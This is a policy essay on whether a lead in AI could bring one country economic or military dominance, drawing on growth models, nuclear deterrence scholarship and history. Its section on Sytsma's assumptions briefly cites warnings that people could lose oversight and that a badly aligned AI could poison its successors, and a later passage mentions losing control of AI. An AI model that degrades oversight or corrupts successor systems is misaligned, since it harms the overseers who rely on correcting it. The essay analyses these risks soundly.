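Suppose λx is −0.15, so copying removes 15 percent of the technology gap each year, and λz is −0.20, so saturation removes 20 percent of the deployment gap each year. If the technology gap starts at 1 and ρ is 0.2, better technology adds 0.2 a year to the deployment gap, which settles at about 1 too. If β is 0.1, learning from this wider use adds 0.1 a year to the technology gap while copying removes 0.15, so the lead shrinks. If β is 0.2, learning adds more than copying removes, and the lead grows.

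In general, the lead widens when:

β × ρ > λx × λz

For the gaps to widen, learning times uptake must exceed diffusion times saturation, which is 0.03 here. With β at 0.1 and ρ at 0.2, learning times uptake is 0.02, and the gaps close at about 3 percent a year. With both at 0.2, it is 0.04, and the gaps widen at about 2.7 percent a year.

A lead that "diverges" in this sense can widen very slowly. A leader whose income is 50 percent higher than the follower's would have about twice the follower's income after 20 years of such widening, and 100 times the follower's income after about 90 years. The follower loses ground throughout, but its government has decades to change the conditions.

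Sytsma represents an intelligence explosion by making λx positive. Better technology then improves itself faster than the follower can copy it. Since λz is negative, the right side of the condition also becomes negative, and the lead widens even if nobody learns anything from using AI.

A shortage of chips changes the process. Sytsma supposes that a country learns only from the AI it can actually run, so the leader's advantage comes to depend on its hardware. The hardware gap grows with Δy, the income gap:

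yearly change in Δh = μ × Δy + λh × Δh

A chip shortage looks like a brake on the leader, but it can also become a barrier against the follower, because the richer country can build its way out sooner. If investment in the rest of the economy responds quickly, the lead widens when:

β × μ > λx × (λh + μ)

With λx again at −0.15 and λh at −0.20, learning must be stronger than 0.45 for the lead to widen if reinvestment, μ, is 0.05. If μ is 0.1, learning need only be stronger than 0.15. Sytsma's range for μ corresponds to investing 0.3 to 10 percent of GDP in AI infrastructure each year, and the upper end would be a wartime effort.

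### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of most of these quantities, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, each time drawing values at random from the ranges in the table. The runs covered head starts of 3, 6, 12 and 24 months, with fast and slow investment, and each run simulated 20 years.

The leader ended up with at least 100 times the follower's income in about half of all runs, with the share ranging from 38.8 to 62.0 percent depending on the length of the head start and the speed of investment. To get from equality to a 100-fold gap, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points faster than the follower every year for 20 years. If it then spent a tenth of its income on AI hardware, it would be spending ten times the follower's whole GDP on hardware each year.

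About a fifth of runs converged toward equality. In the remaining runs, more than a quarter of the total, the lead was widening but had not reached 100-fold, and the leader was on average only about 30 percent richer after 20 years.

Longer head starts made extreme gaps more common. With fast investment, the gap reached 100-fold in 45.8 percent of runs after a three-month head start and in 62.0 percent after a 24-month one. But the share of runs that converged stayed near 20 percent regardless of the head start's length. In this model, the strength of the feedback determines whether the lead widens, while the length of the head start mainly affects how far it has widened by year 20.

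These shares are not probabilities, because they depend on the ranges Sytsma chose. Technology reinforces itself when λx is positive, and the lead is then bound to widen. Because λx ranges from −0.30 to 0.50, this happens in about five-eighths of the draws. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 had self-reinforcing technology. Reinvestment in hardware drove 80 of the others, and the loop between learning and uptake drove two. The gap reached 100-fold in nearly four-fifths of the runs with self-reinforcing technology and about one-twentieth of the runs without it.

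The upper limit of 0.50 rests on a series of guesses. Sytsma began with Eth and Davidson's estimate that AI software becomes twice as efficient about every six months, then assumed that automated research would make that progress four times faster, that half of software progress matters for the wider economy, and that a quarter of the speedup remains after others copy it. If the upper limit were 0.10 instead, technology would reinforce itself in only a quarter of the draws.

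The result also depends on how fast copying is assumed to be. At Sytsma's fastest rate, copying halves the technology gap in a little over two years. In Gan's model of a pause in AI development, imitation alone halves the gap between AI models in six and a half months. At that speed, with λz still at −0.20, the lead would widen only if learning and uptake were both about 0.5, rather than a little under 0.2. Technology probably spreads more slowly across an entire economy than between AI models, so neither number is conclusive.

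Sytsma also tested whether two strategies would let the follower stop the process once the leader had become five times as rich. *Full-stack denial* combines controls on advanced chips with limits on supply chains and infrastructure to slow the leader's research and building. *Ecosystem containment* uses technical standards, procurement rules and restrictions on vendors to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets.

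| Strategy and strength | 100-fold gaps avoided, with self-reinforcing technology | 100-fold gaps avoided, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Denial, medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Denial, strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Containment, medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Containment, strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

The right-hand column rests on only about 80 runs, but the contrast is large. Denial can break a feedback loop that depends on chips and income, but an intelligence explosion continues without them. Acting sooner helps in that case, though strong denial at an early stage still prevented only about a quarter of the extreme gaps. Denial would also be difficult in practice. The United States can restrict China's access to chips because it and its allies control much of the supply, whereas in Sytsma's scenario a country with a fifth of the leader's income would have to control something the leader could not do without.

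The model leaves out several things that could slow a real leader down. In the main version, AI can replace human labor perfectly, so a shortage of people never limits production. Sytsma's alternative version, in which some work still requires people, also allows a decisive economic advantage, but the gains from wider use of AI are weaker while it does only a small share of the work. The model also has no trade in goods and services between the two sides, and copying does not become easier as the gap grows. Sytsma notes that if copying did become easier, the lead could end up very large but finite instead of widening endlessly.

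Sytsma also assumes that AI systems do what their operators want. That is a strong assumption for an intelligence explosion, because people would be doing less and less of the research. Chan and colleagues warn that people could lose both the chance and the expertise to notice problems, and that a badly aligned system could "poison" its successors. The model also leaves out the costs of unemployment and retraining, although Sytsma acknowledges that these could create political limits on deployment. A supporter of the adaptation account would object that the model ignores the leading government's need to win elections.

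### Whether one country could outgrow the world

In Sytsma's model the leader has a single rival. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay by Tom Davidson, asks whether a country could outgrow all the others combined without attacking anyone. Davidson's argument depends on growth that keeps speeding up. Today a rich country cannot simply turn its output into more workers. With AGI and capable robots it could, and the additional workers would produce the output to build still more of them. Davidson represents this with:

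Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − k × Y0 × t)

Here Y0 is a country's initial output, Y(t) is its output after *t* years, and *k* sets how strongly size speeds up growth. The growth rate is *k* times current output, so a bigger economy grows faster.

If an economy's annual growth rate is *k* times its size and *k* is 0.001, economies of size 30 and 20 start out growing at 3 and 2 percent a year. After 30 years, the larger one has reached 30 / (1 − 0.9) = 300 and is growing at 30 percent a year, while the smaller has reached 20 / (1 − 0.6) = 50 and is growing at 5 percent. The larger economy started out 1.5 times as big and is now six times as big. If both had grown at the same rate, it would still be 1.5 times as big.

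The lead measured in years has not changed, though. The smaller economy needs about 17 years to reach 30, where the larger one began, and it will reach 300 about 17 years after the larger one did. The gap in size grows only because growth is speeding up. The equation cannot hold forever, since it gives the larger economy infinite output after 33 years. Once growth slows, the smaller economy can catch up, unless the larger one has by then taken something that nobody else can get. Davidson considers resources in space as one possibility. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so a country that claimed much of the rest could make its dominance permanent.

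Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth this much. Even if it does, trade weakens the argument. If countries trade freely, the size of the whole trading bloc determines how fast its members grow. The United States has about a quarter of world output, so the rest of the world could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or bloc would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. Davidson thinks AI could lift the United States alone above that level, and notes that the United States and its allies together are already there.

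Supply chains are another obstacle, since no country can make advanced chips alone. Davidson imagines the United States, with more than half of world output, cutting off trade so suddenly that every country's output falls by two-thirds. The US share would stay the same, and at very high growth rates the country would soon recover the loss. But a country that lost access to the Dutch company ASML's chipmaking machines could suffer more than the countries that still had them.

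Davidson finds copying the most convincing objection. American companies would want to sell AI services abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. An American AI might show workers in a German factory how to build better robots, which would then build more robots in Germany. To stop the technology from spreading, the US government would have to block profitable sales by its own companies. Davidson tentatively concludes that a leading country could outgrow the world only with a large, well-coordinated effort to prevent this spread. The most likely version would be the United States and its allies extending their controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries.

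Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write the *AI 2027* scenario, thinks copying would be harder than this suggests. In a discussion with Davidson, he argued that spying, leaks and reverse engineering all happen at human speed. If AI made the leader's progress 100 times faster, the leader would make 50 years of ordinary progress in six months, and rivals would be copying products that were already obsolete. Fewer secrets would leak, too, because AI systems rather than people would hold them. He concluded that even a small country could outgrow the rest if it was far enough ahead and nobody attacked or blockaded it.

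Davidson replied that followers' own AI would speed up copying too, but conceded that in an explosion as fast as the one in *AI 2027*, AI that was six months behind might be too weak to keep up. Davidson and Kokotajlo still disagreed about the physical economy. Davidson thought that building factories and robots could take many more years, giving other countries time to get equally good AI and catch up. Kokotajlo expected the industrial boom to overlap with the software explosion, so that the leader would own most of the world's useful machinery before anyone else was ready.

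Kokotajlo allowed that a rival with much more compute could overcome a head start. If Israel were six months ahead, for example, but the United States had more than ten times its compute, the United States would probably catch up quickly. By this reasoning, a Chinese lead would be harder to keep than an American one, because the United States has most of the world's compute and several times as much as China.

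## Whether a lead in AI brings military dominance

A country could make its advantage permanent by disarming its rivals before its lead in AI shrinks. That would give it what Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* calls a decisive strategic advantage, which is more than the decisive economic advantage in Sytsma's model. North Korea's economy is far less than a hundredth the size of America's, but its nuclear weapons protect it from invasion. A leader in AI would also have to overcome nuclear weapons to dominate China or Russia.

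### From better AI to better weapons

The best-known forecast of this kind is in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness* (2024) by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He expects superintelligence to provide billions of automated scientists and engineers, who would make a century of military progress in less than a decade. Robot factories would then produce the new weapons in huge numbers, including thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

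Aschenbrenner's main historical example is the Gulf War of 1991. An American-led coalition, whose weapons were 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's, destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks in a 100-hour ground war and lost 31 of its own. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a lead of a few months might be enough if an intelligence explosion were fast enough.

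How much a lead matters depends on how fast technology is advancing. If military technology advanced at ten times its normal pace, a two-year lead would put the leader 20 years ahead by today's standards, as in the Gulf War. For the recent American lead of seven months to give the same advantage, technology would have to advance about 34 times as fast as normal. Aschenbrenner also suggests that the leader could take a shortcut, without new factories, by using superhuman hacking to shut down a rival's forces.

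*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) sets out two conditions for a decisive military advantage. The leader's military power has to improve suddenly, because a gradual improvement would give rivals time to build their own systems or intervene. The leader also has to be able to defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent. The Gulf War provides little evidence about this second condition, since Iraq had no nuclear weapons.

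A lead in AI may not bring military dominance. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, imagine AI advancing through numbered levels of ability. A country at level 30 might overwhelm one at level 15 but not one at level 29. They add that military strength may depend mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones, and that progress in robotics has been comparatively slow. A country with excellent designs but few factories would need time to build its weapons, and its rivals could use that time to catch up.

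### The problem of nuclear retaliation

Nuclear deterrence rests on the *second strike*, a country's ability to retaliate after an enemy has attacked its nuclear forces. In an essay in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon examines whether AI could remove this ability. Before nuclear weapons, a country could threaten an enemy's population only after defeating its army, but a nuclear state can destroy an enemy's cities even while losing on the battlefield. Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which the side that cares more about the outcome can bid higher by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. A richer economy or a better army therefore gives much less leverage than it used to.

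To overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent, a country would need either a first strike that destroys all of the rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defense against them. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could provide both. In his account, better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, and swarms of tiny drones would sabotage weapons on the ground.

Suppose a country has to destroy 100 targets and has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, it has only a 37 percent chance of destroying all 100. Even at 99.9 percent per target, it has about a one in ten chance of missing at least one, and a single surviving missile can destroy a city. The attacker also cannot rehearse the operation, so it would not know whether its chance per target was really 99 percent or only 90. Fearon doubts that any AI could reliably estimate the odds of an event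 that depends on thousands of untested steps.

The defender can make the problem harder by adding decoys, cutting its launch systems off from outside networks, and choosing routes at random, so that no amount of intelligence can predict them. If AI made the oceans transparent, the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Qinghai Lake. An enemy could also evade a perfect missile defense by smuggling small nuclear devices into the country.

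Fearon's argument is strong when the rival has time to respond. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) identifies its weak point: governments take very long to modify strategic weapons. If AI sped up science enough, an attacker might find new ways through a defense faster than the defender could rebuild it. The paper adds that the United States has developed many weapons it chose not to deploy, which do not share the weaknesses of its present deterrent. Much therefore depends on whether nuclear states prepare before such AI arrives.

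A first strike does not have to be certain to succeed for the danger to grow. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) sets out the standard calculation. Attacking is worthwhile only if:

V > (I + (1 − π) × D) / π

Suppose a country is considering a strike to disarm its rival, and the damage from retaliation if the strike failed would be 100 times the up-front cost of acting. If the strike has a 50% chance of success, the gain from disarming the rival has to be worth more than 102 times that cost. If AI raised the chance to 90%, a gain of about 12 times the cost would be enough. The decision depends on what the government believes the chance of success is, and that belief could be badly wrong.

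In the model of an AGI race, the threat of retaliation no longer restrains anyone. Whoever gets AGI first dominates completely, and holding back does not make a catastrophe less likely, since the rival may cause one anyway. But this result follows from the assumption that AGI defeats every deterrent, which Fearon disputes.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes a "strategic monopoly," which would cancel a rival's nuclear deterrent, from a weaker "subnuclear dominance," which would leave it in place. A state with subnuclear dominance could, for example, suddenly wreck an opponent's infrastructure with a cyberweapon. Fearon expects smaller gains. He grants that AI could help a country seize or hold territory that nobody would fight a nuclear war over, as drones helped Azerbaijan take Nagorno-Karabakh. It might also help China disable American forces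 early in an attack on Taiwan. These losses would be serious for the countries concerned but would fall far short of giving the winner world domination.

### How rivals could respond

A country that expects to lose the race can do more than try to build faster, and its cheapest option may be to steal the leader's model weights. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale, where the top level means being able to stop top-priority operations by well-resourced states. Observers generally put AI companies at level two or three.

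Better security would not guarantee the leader's advantage, according to Katzke and Futerman, because rivals will keep up if they can steal its work and may attack if they cannot. The leader could avoid both outcomes only if its rivals did not understand what was at stake, if it could hide the whole project, or if the rivals thought they were likely to win anyway. Hiding the project seems unrealistic because it needs enormous data centers and power supplies. If rivals thought they were likely to win, the race would be so close that nobody would have time to spare for safety.

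Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of attack could keep the peace, an arrangement they call *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Any state that tried to win a monopoly on superintelligence would expect its rivals to disable the project. Rivals would begin with espionage, then move to covert sabotage such as spoiling a training run, then to open cyberattacks on data centers or their power plants, and only then to missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that burying a data center would make it take three to five times as long to build and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and insiders and hackers could still get in.

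A threat to sabotage a rival's AI projects works only if the rival believes it. The RAND paper *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. There is also no obvious threshold at which to attack, because AI improves gradually and outsiders see only part of the progress. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that algorithms and chips would keep improving until a dangerous project no longer needed a giant data center that a rival could target. They conclude that sabotage could delay AI but not stop it permanently. If companies became very good at keeping hackers out, rivals could attack only with missiles, which would make the standoff much more dangerous.

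*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to such critics, argues that no superpower would do nothing while a rival turned its lead into permanent dominance. That seems plausible as a claim about motives, but it does not show that sabotage would succeed or stay limited.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, October 2026) gives reasons to doubt that a nuclear power would start a war over a data center. Superintelligence is still hypothetical, so leaders may dismiss it, and it is hard to imagine them attacking a nuclear-armed country over work that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and a government might take a similar risk if it saw a rival's AI going through an intelligence explosion. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced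 chips, is the most likely place for such a crisis.

The paper's title names three risks. The first is that the other side wins, the second is war, and the third is that nobody wins because people lose control of the AI. An intelligence explosion gives the leader its best chance of pulling far ahead, but it also leaves the least time to check that the systems can be controlled. A country that loses control of its AI has no strategic advantage, however advanced it is.

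Rendall and colleagues also explain why the race could be unstable even if Fearon is right about nuclear weapons. Inspectors can't count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, so two governments can look at the same evidence and both conclude that they would win a war. Even an unfounded fear of a disarming strike could make a nuclear state quicker to fire in a crisis.

Whether a government should race depends partly on what it expects its rival to do. Katzke and Futerman describe the situation as a *trust dilemma*, in which each side prefers mutual restraint but will race if it thinks the other is racing. In their illustration, each side gets 10 if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a country does better by holding back unless it is at least 89 percent sure that its rival will race. But the numbers are invented, and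 if racing alone were worth 9, the threshold would fall to 50 percent. People who expect the winner to dominate the world safely would put the value above 10, and then racing would always be the better choice. Much of the disagreement about racing is therefore about how likely a controllable victory is.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The American monopoly on atomic bombs is one clear historical test of a pure first-mover lead in a decisive weapon. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* dates the monopoly from the first American test on July 16, 1945, to the first Soviet test on August 29, 1949. Those 49 months are seven times the average American lead over China in AI since 2023.

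The end of the American nuclear monopoly in 1949 surprised Washington. American Heritage's *1949 Fifty Years Ago* (1999) reports that experts had predicted a Soviet bomb around 1952. The Soviet Union had known for years that a bomb was possible, and its spies had obtained details of the American design. The first Soviet bomb was nearly a copy of the one the United States dropped on Nagasaki.

The United States gained little in negotiations from its nuclear monopoly. In June 1946 it presented the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would take control of dangerous nuclear work and the United States would then give up its bombs. Violators would face punishment that no country could veto. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) studies this effort and others between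 1944 and 1951, none of which prevented an arms race.

The American atomic monopoly did not stop the Soviet Union from backing the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in February 1948 or blockading West Berlin from that June until May 1949. A chapter in American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy* calls the strategy of atomic monopoly futile. One reason may be that the threat was weaker than it looked, since the United States had only about 50 bombs in mid-1948 and its leaders had little wish to use them against a recent ally.

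The bomb may have achieved more as a deterrent. In *The End of the U.S. Nuclear Monopoly* (2021), Warren and Siracusa write that all Western military plans against Soviet aggression relied on it. Nobody can show whether Stalin would have attacked Western Europe without it. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway argued that the monopoly probably made the Soviet Union more careful about using force, but also less willing to compromise because Stalin did not want to look intimidated.

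Historians also disagree about how hard the United States tried to use its advantage. Gar Alperovitz argued that President Truman bombed Japan partly to impress the Soviet Union, a policy he called "atomic diplomacy." American Foreign Relations judges this overstated and reports a consensus that Truman was thinking mainly about ending the war. If Truman did set out to intimidate Stalin, he gained very little from four years of nuclear monopoly, but if he barely tried, a more ruthless government might have gained more.

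Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States later considered crippling China's nuclear program. The United States did neither. A government with a short lead in AI would also have to decide whether to act against a rival before it caught up, and would have only months to do so.

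Supporters of the dominance doctrine can reasonably object that the comparison is unfair because AI, unlike an atomic bomb, may help build better versions of itself. A superintelligence might also be able to find and destroy every rival laboratory, which the United States could not do to the Soviet Union in 1947. Still, a monopoly on the most destructive weapon in the world did not automatically give the United States control over a determined rival.

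### Why pioneers do not always gain most

Most military inventions are less dramatic than the atomic bomb, and the country that invents them often doesn't benefit the most. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, explained this pattern in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) with his *adoption-capacity theory*. He argued that which countries benefit from a new way of fighting depends on how much money it requires and how much an organization has to change to adopt it. The money required depends partly on whether a military can borrow from cheaper civilian technology. The organizational changes can include retraining officers, breaking up powerful branches or giving up a traditional idea of the organization's main task.

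If an innovation is expensive but fits existing habits, rich and established powers adopt it and keep their lead. If it is cheap but requires a great deal of reorganization, newer or more flexible forces can overtake them. If it is expensive and also requires a great deal of reorganization, few countries manage to adopt it, and those that do can keep their advantage for a long time.

Britain was the first country to use tanks in battle, on the Somme in September 1916. The Treaty of Versailles banned Germany from having any. Yet in 1940 Germany defeated France in six weeks with fewer tanks than the Allies had. Germany had grouped its tanks into armored divisions with motorized infantry and radios, and coordinated them with aircraft, while the French army spread many of its tanks among the infantry. The German advantage did not last either. By 1943 the Soviet army had learned to fight in a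 similar way and was producing more tanks.

Aircraft carriers followed a similar course. Britain completed the first one with a full-length flight deck, HMS Argus, in 1918. But for most of the next two decades the air force, not the navy, controlled Britain's naval aircraft, and British admirals expected planes mainly to scout for battleships and slow down enemy ships. The United States and Japan made the carrier's aircraft a main striking force, and by 1942 carriers were deciding battles in the Pacific. The American lead in carriers has lasted more than 80 years. This fits Horowitz's theory well, since carriers are very expensive and hard to operate.

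The theory gives no single answer for AI. In a 2018 article, Horowitz argued that military uses close to commercial AI would spread quickly, making first-mover advantages hard to keep. Systems that need enormous amounts of compute would favor the richest countries. Organizational factors may matter more. Fearon expects delays between an AI's idea for a weapon and an army that can use it, because factories, training and thousands of small decisions come in between. He suspects that the greatest military gains may go to whichever country uses AI to transform its defense industry, and that this transformation depends more on government and society than on the AI.

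The strongest reply is that a sufficiently advanced AI could remove these obstacles, since an army of robots would have no officers to resist the change. But people would still have to decide to replace their generals and build the factories, and they might reasonably hesitate to give an untested system that much power. The theory probably applies well to AI that assists soldiers, but it is less certain to apply to AI that replaces them.

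### Security leads in 2026

By 2026, AI companies had computer security abilities they considered too dangerous to share freely. In April, Anthropic restricted access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of a leap in its hacking ability. Through a program called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organizations so they could secure their own software. Epoch AI (June 2026) reviewed the public evidence and found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws had jumped to about seven months ahead of the trend. It was less clear that the model had become much better at finding flaws.

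The exclusive period was short. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Rivals were also catching up, as GLM 5.3's attacks on Firefox showed.

A lead of a few months can still be valuable. The organizations with early access could fix their software before others had similar tools. An attacker could have used the same months to break in and leave hidden access that might outlast the lead. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that power grids and water systems often run unpatched software for years, so they could remain exposed long after rivals catch up. None of this comes close to disabling a nuclear arsenal, but it does show that companies and governments may have only months to decide whether to use these tools for defense or attack.

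Weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages, payments and military communications secret, could be worth more. OpenAI and Anthropic told the US government about weaknesses their AI research had found, which they say pose no immediate threat to the public. In early December, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause this research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. In a joint statement on December 5, the companies did not announce a pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks.

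A government that alone knew of such a weakness could read its rivals' secrets until they noticed. But it would have to leave its own citizens exposed, since telling them to switch to safer methods would warn everyone else. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (December 2026) argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

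## What steam, electricity and computers did to the ranking of nations

A country with an AI capability that nobody else has may have only months to use it, whereas past changes in the ranking of nations took decades. The historian Paul Kennedy found that countries usually gained economic leadership first and later turned it into military and political influence. People who compare AI with steam or electricity are therefore making a claim about how one country becomes more productive than its rivals, and scholars disagree about how that happens.

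In the 1980s, American policymakers feared losing economic leadership to Japan, whose firms were ahead in new industries such as consumer electronics and semiconductors (Wellisz 2024, *Tomorrow's Electricity*). Japanese firms dominated many of those markets, but Japan never overtook the United States, and its growth slowed sharply after 1990.

### Two theories of how countries rise

In the usual explanation, *leading-sector theory*, a country rises by dominating innovation in a few new, fast-growing industries, as Britain did in cotton textiles. Until its rivals learn to make the same products, the country can export them at high prices and invest the profits. The political scientist Daniel Drezner, quoted in The Republic, wrote that great powers had come to dominate through "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors." A government that believed this would cultivate its best scientists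 and try to stop their discoveries from leaking abroad.

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding proposes a competing theory that a country rises by spreading a general-purpose technology through its whole economy faster than its rivals do. No country can monopolize something as broad as electricity. Several countries get access to it at about the same time, and each country's gains depend on how many of its industries learn to use it.

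Learning to use a general-purpose technology is slow because the technology does little on its own. A brewery and a shipyard each have to redesign their equipment and routines around it, which takes people with enough engineering knowledge. Ding therefore puts most weight on education. When engineering schools turn new methods into standard courses, firms far from the inventors can apply them. "It is ordinary engineers, not heroic inventors, who matter most," he writes in a passage discussed in The New Bazaar's podcast interview *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (2024).

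Ding compared the two theories in ECIPE's *How Embracing New Technologies Defines Great Powers*, a 2025 interview with a Brussels think tank.

| | Leading-sector theory | Ding's theory |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Large gains soon after the invention | Small gains at first, large ones after decades |
| Breadth | Growth comes from one or two new industries | Growth comes from many industries, old and new |
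| What decides the ranking | Who innovates first and keeps the innovation at home | Who puts the technology to use most widely at home |
| Institutions | Elite research and protection of secrets | Training that gives many people ordinary engineering skills |

Ding's claim is narrower than his book's title suggests. He tries to explain only how new technology contributed to the power of Britain and the United States, not everything that made them powerful. He measures success mainly by productivity, or how much an economy produces from its workers and capital, because he considers it the main source of long-term growth.

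### Britain overtakes the Netherlands and France

British inventors produced many of the famous machines of the first industrial revolution, including the spinning jenny, the water frame and James Watt's steam engine. But French inventors made major breakthroughs too. In 1799, Louis-Nicolas Robert patented a machine in France for making continuous sheets of paper, and engineers in England turned it into a commercial success a few years later.

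According to leading-sector theory, Britain's gains should have come soon after its inventions. The spinning jenny and the water frame date from the 1760s, but productivity and industrial output began to rise steeply only decades later. Ding attributes the rise to the spread of iron machinery through many industries. He argues that Britain had far more people who understood applied mechanics, though no special advantage in brilliant inventors. Some learned it at evening lectures and mechanics' institutes, but the institutes spread only in the 1820s, so apprenticeships must have mattered more for most of the period.

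Another possible explanation is coal, which was cheap and plentiful in Britain. Ding replies that the Netherlands also had cheap access to coal by the time iron machinery took off. *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution* (2023), by the economic historians Morgan Kelly, Joel Mokyr and Cormac Ó Gráda, gives him some independent support. They compared English counties between the 1760s and the 1830s and found that industry grew where wages were low and mechanical skills were high. Being close to coal explained little. But the factors that explain differences between English counties may not explain the differences between England and France.

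Economic historians disagree about how broad British growth was. Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley argued that productivity rose quickly in only a few industries, such as cotton and iron, which fits leading-sector theory. In 1997 Peter Temin used trade data to argue that progress was broader, and Ding's theory depends on something close to this view. If only cotton and iron had improved, Temin reasoned, Britain should have started importing its other manufactured goods, since its workers would have earned more by moving into cotton and iron. Instead it went on exporting many of them. Harley and Crafts then built a model in which Britain would have exported those goods even if progress had been narrow, because its farms could not feed a growing population and it had to pay for imported food.

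Even if Temin is right, Britain is a poor test of the two theories. It led in many of the inventions and also spread machinery most widely, so either theory can explain its success.

### The United States overtakes Britain and Germany does not

The second industrial revolution, from about 1870 to 1913, is a better test because Germany, the leading scientific country, did not gain the most. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that American output per person rose from 77 percent of the British level in 1870 to 108 percent in 1913, while Germany's rose from 58 to 74 percent.

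Germany dominated chemistry, the most science-based industry of the time, and made most of the world's synthetic dyes by 1913. The best American chemistry students went to Germany for their doctorates. But American universities, with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) among the first, turned chemical manufacturing into a general subject, chemical engineering. Students learned processes such as crystallization, useful in making dyes, refining oil and preserving food. Ding argues that the United States gained more from applying ordinary chemistry in many industries than Germany did from inventing the best dyes.

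Ding's main example is machine tools, the machines that cut and shape metal. Britain had pioneered many of them, but American manufacturers used them to make interchangeable parts, which workers could assemble without filing each one to fit. The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg showed how these methods spread between industries. Toolmakers who had solved a problem for gun manufacturers sold the solution to makers of sewing machines, and later of bicycles and cars. The United States also trained many mechanical engineers at new technical schools and at the land-grant colleges that the federal government had supported since 1862.

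The United States had other advantages, including about twice Britain's population by 1913, a huge domestic market that made mass production worthwhile, and abundant raw materials. Gavin Wright, an economic historian, found in 1990 that American manufactured exports relied heavily on natural resources, and increasingly so between 1880 and 1920. In 1913 the country produced about two-thirds of the world's oil and more than half of its copper. Wright and Paul David later argued that this abundance was partly the result of greater American effort in geological surveys and mining schools, since other countries had large deposits too. If they are right, the resource advantage depended partly on the widespread technical skills that Ding emphasizes.

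Stephen Broadberry found that American manufacturing workers were already about twice as productive as British ones around 1870, and that the ratio had changed little by 1913. He concluded that the United States overtook Britain mainly because service industries improved and workers left farming. This fits Ding's prediction that growth comes from many industries, but if American factories already had their lead, machine tools cannot have done much to change the ranking in this period.

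The answer also depends on whether a country wants wealth or military power. Germany never passed Britain in productivity, but by 1913 it made more than twice as much steel and its total output was slightly larger. It then fought Britain, France and Russia for years. Its leading sectors helped make it dangerous even though it was not the richest country. Someone worried about war might reasonably give leading sectors more weight than Ding does.

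### Japan catches up and stalls

Japan is the strongest case against leading-sector theory, because the theory predicted a change in the ranking that never came. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen make this point in Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025), *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, a set of four reviews with a reply from Ding. Ding told The New Bazaar that Japan was once only about 30 percent as productive as the United States and at one point narrowed the gap to about 5 percent.

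Ding argues that Japan then fell behind because computers spread faster and more widely through the American economy. Japan had excellent manufacturers, but its service industries lagged. American universities were free to set up computer science courses, while Japan's education ministry tried to control the software curriculum and favored a few centers of excellence. The United States therefore had a broader supply of programmers when its productivity boom began in the mid-1990s.

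The United States and Japan differed less in invention than this account suggests. Americans had invented the transistor, the integrated circuit and the microprocessor, and American companies still led in processors and software when Japan led in memory chips and televisions. Part of the American boom came from making computers and chips. The economist Robert Gordon argued in 2000 that almost all of the lasting acceleration in productivity growth came from manufacturing durable goods, including computers. Later studies also found large gains in retail and wholesale trade, which supports Ding. But the United States was a leading inventor as well as the widest user.

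David Kang, one of the reviewers in Drezner and colleagues, offers the simpler explanation that Japan was too small. With about half the American population, it would have had to produce about twice as much per person to match total American output. Kang also blames Japan's failure to reform its economy, which grew by less than 1 percent a year from 1990 to 2019. At 3 percent, it would have been nearly twice as large by 2019. The collapse of Japan's property and stock prices around 1990, which left banks with bad loans for years, is another possible cause that has little to do with computers.

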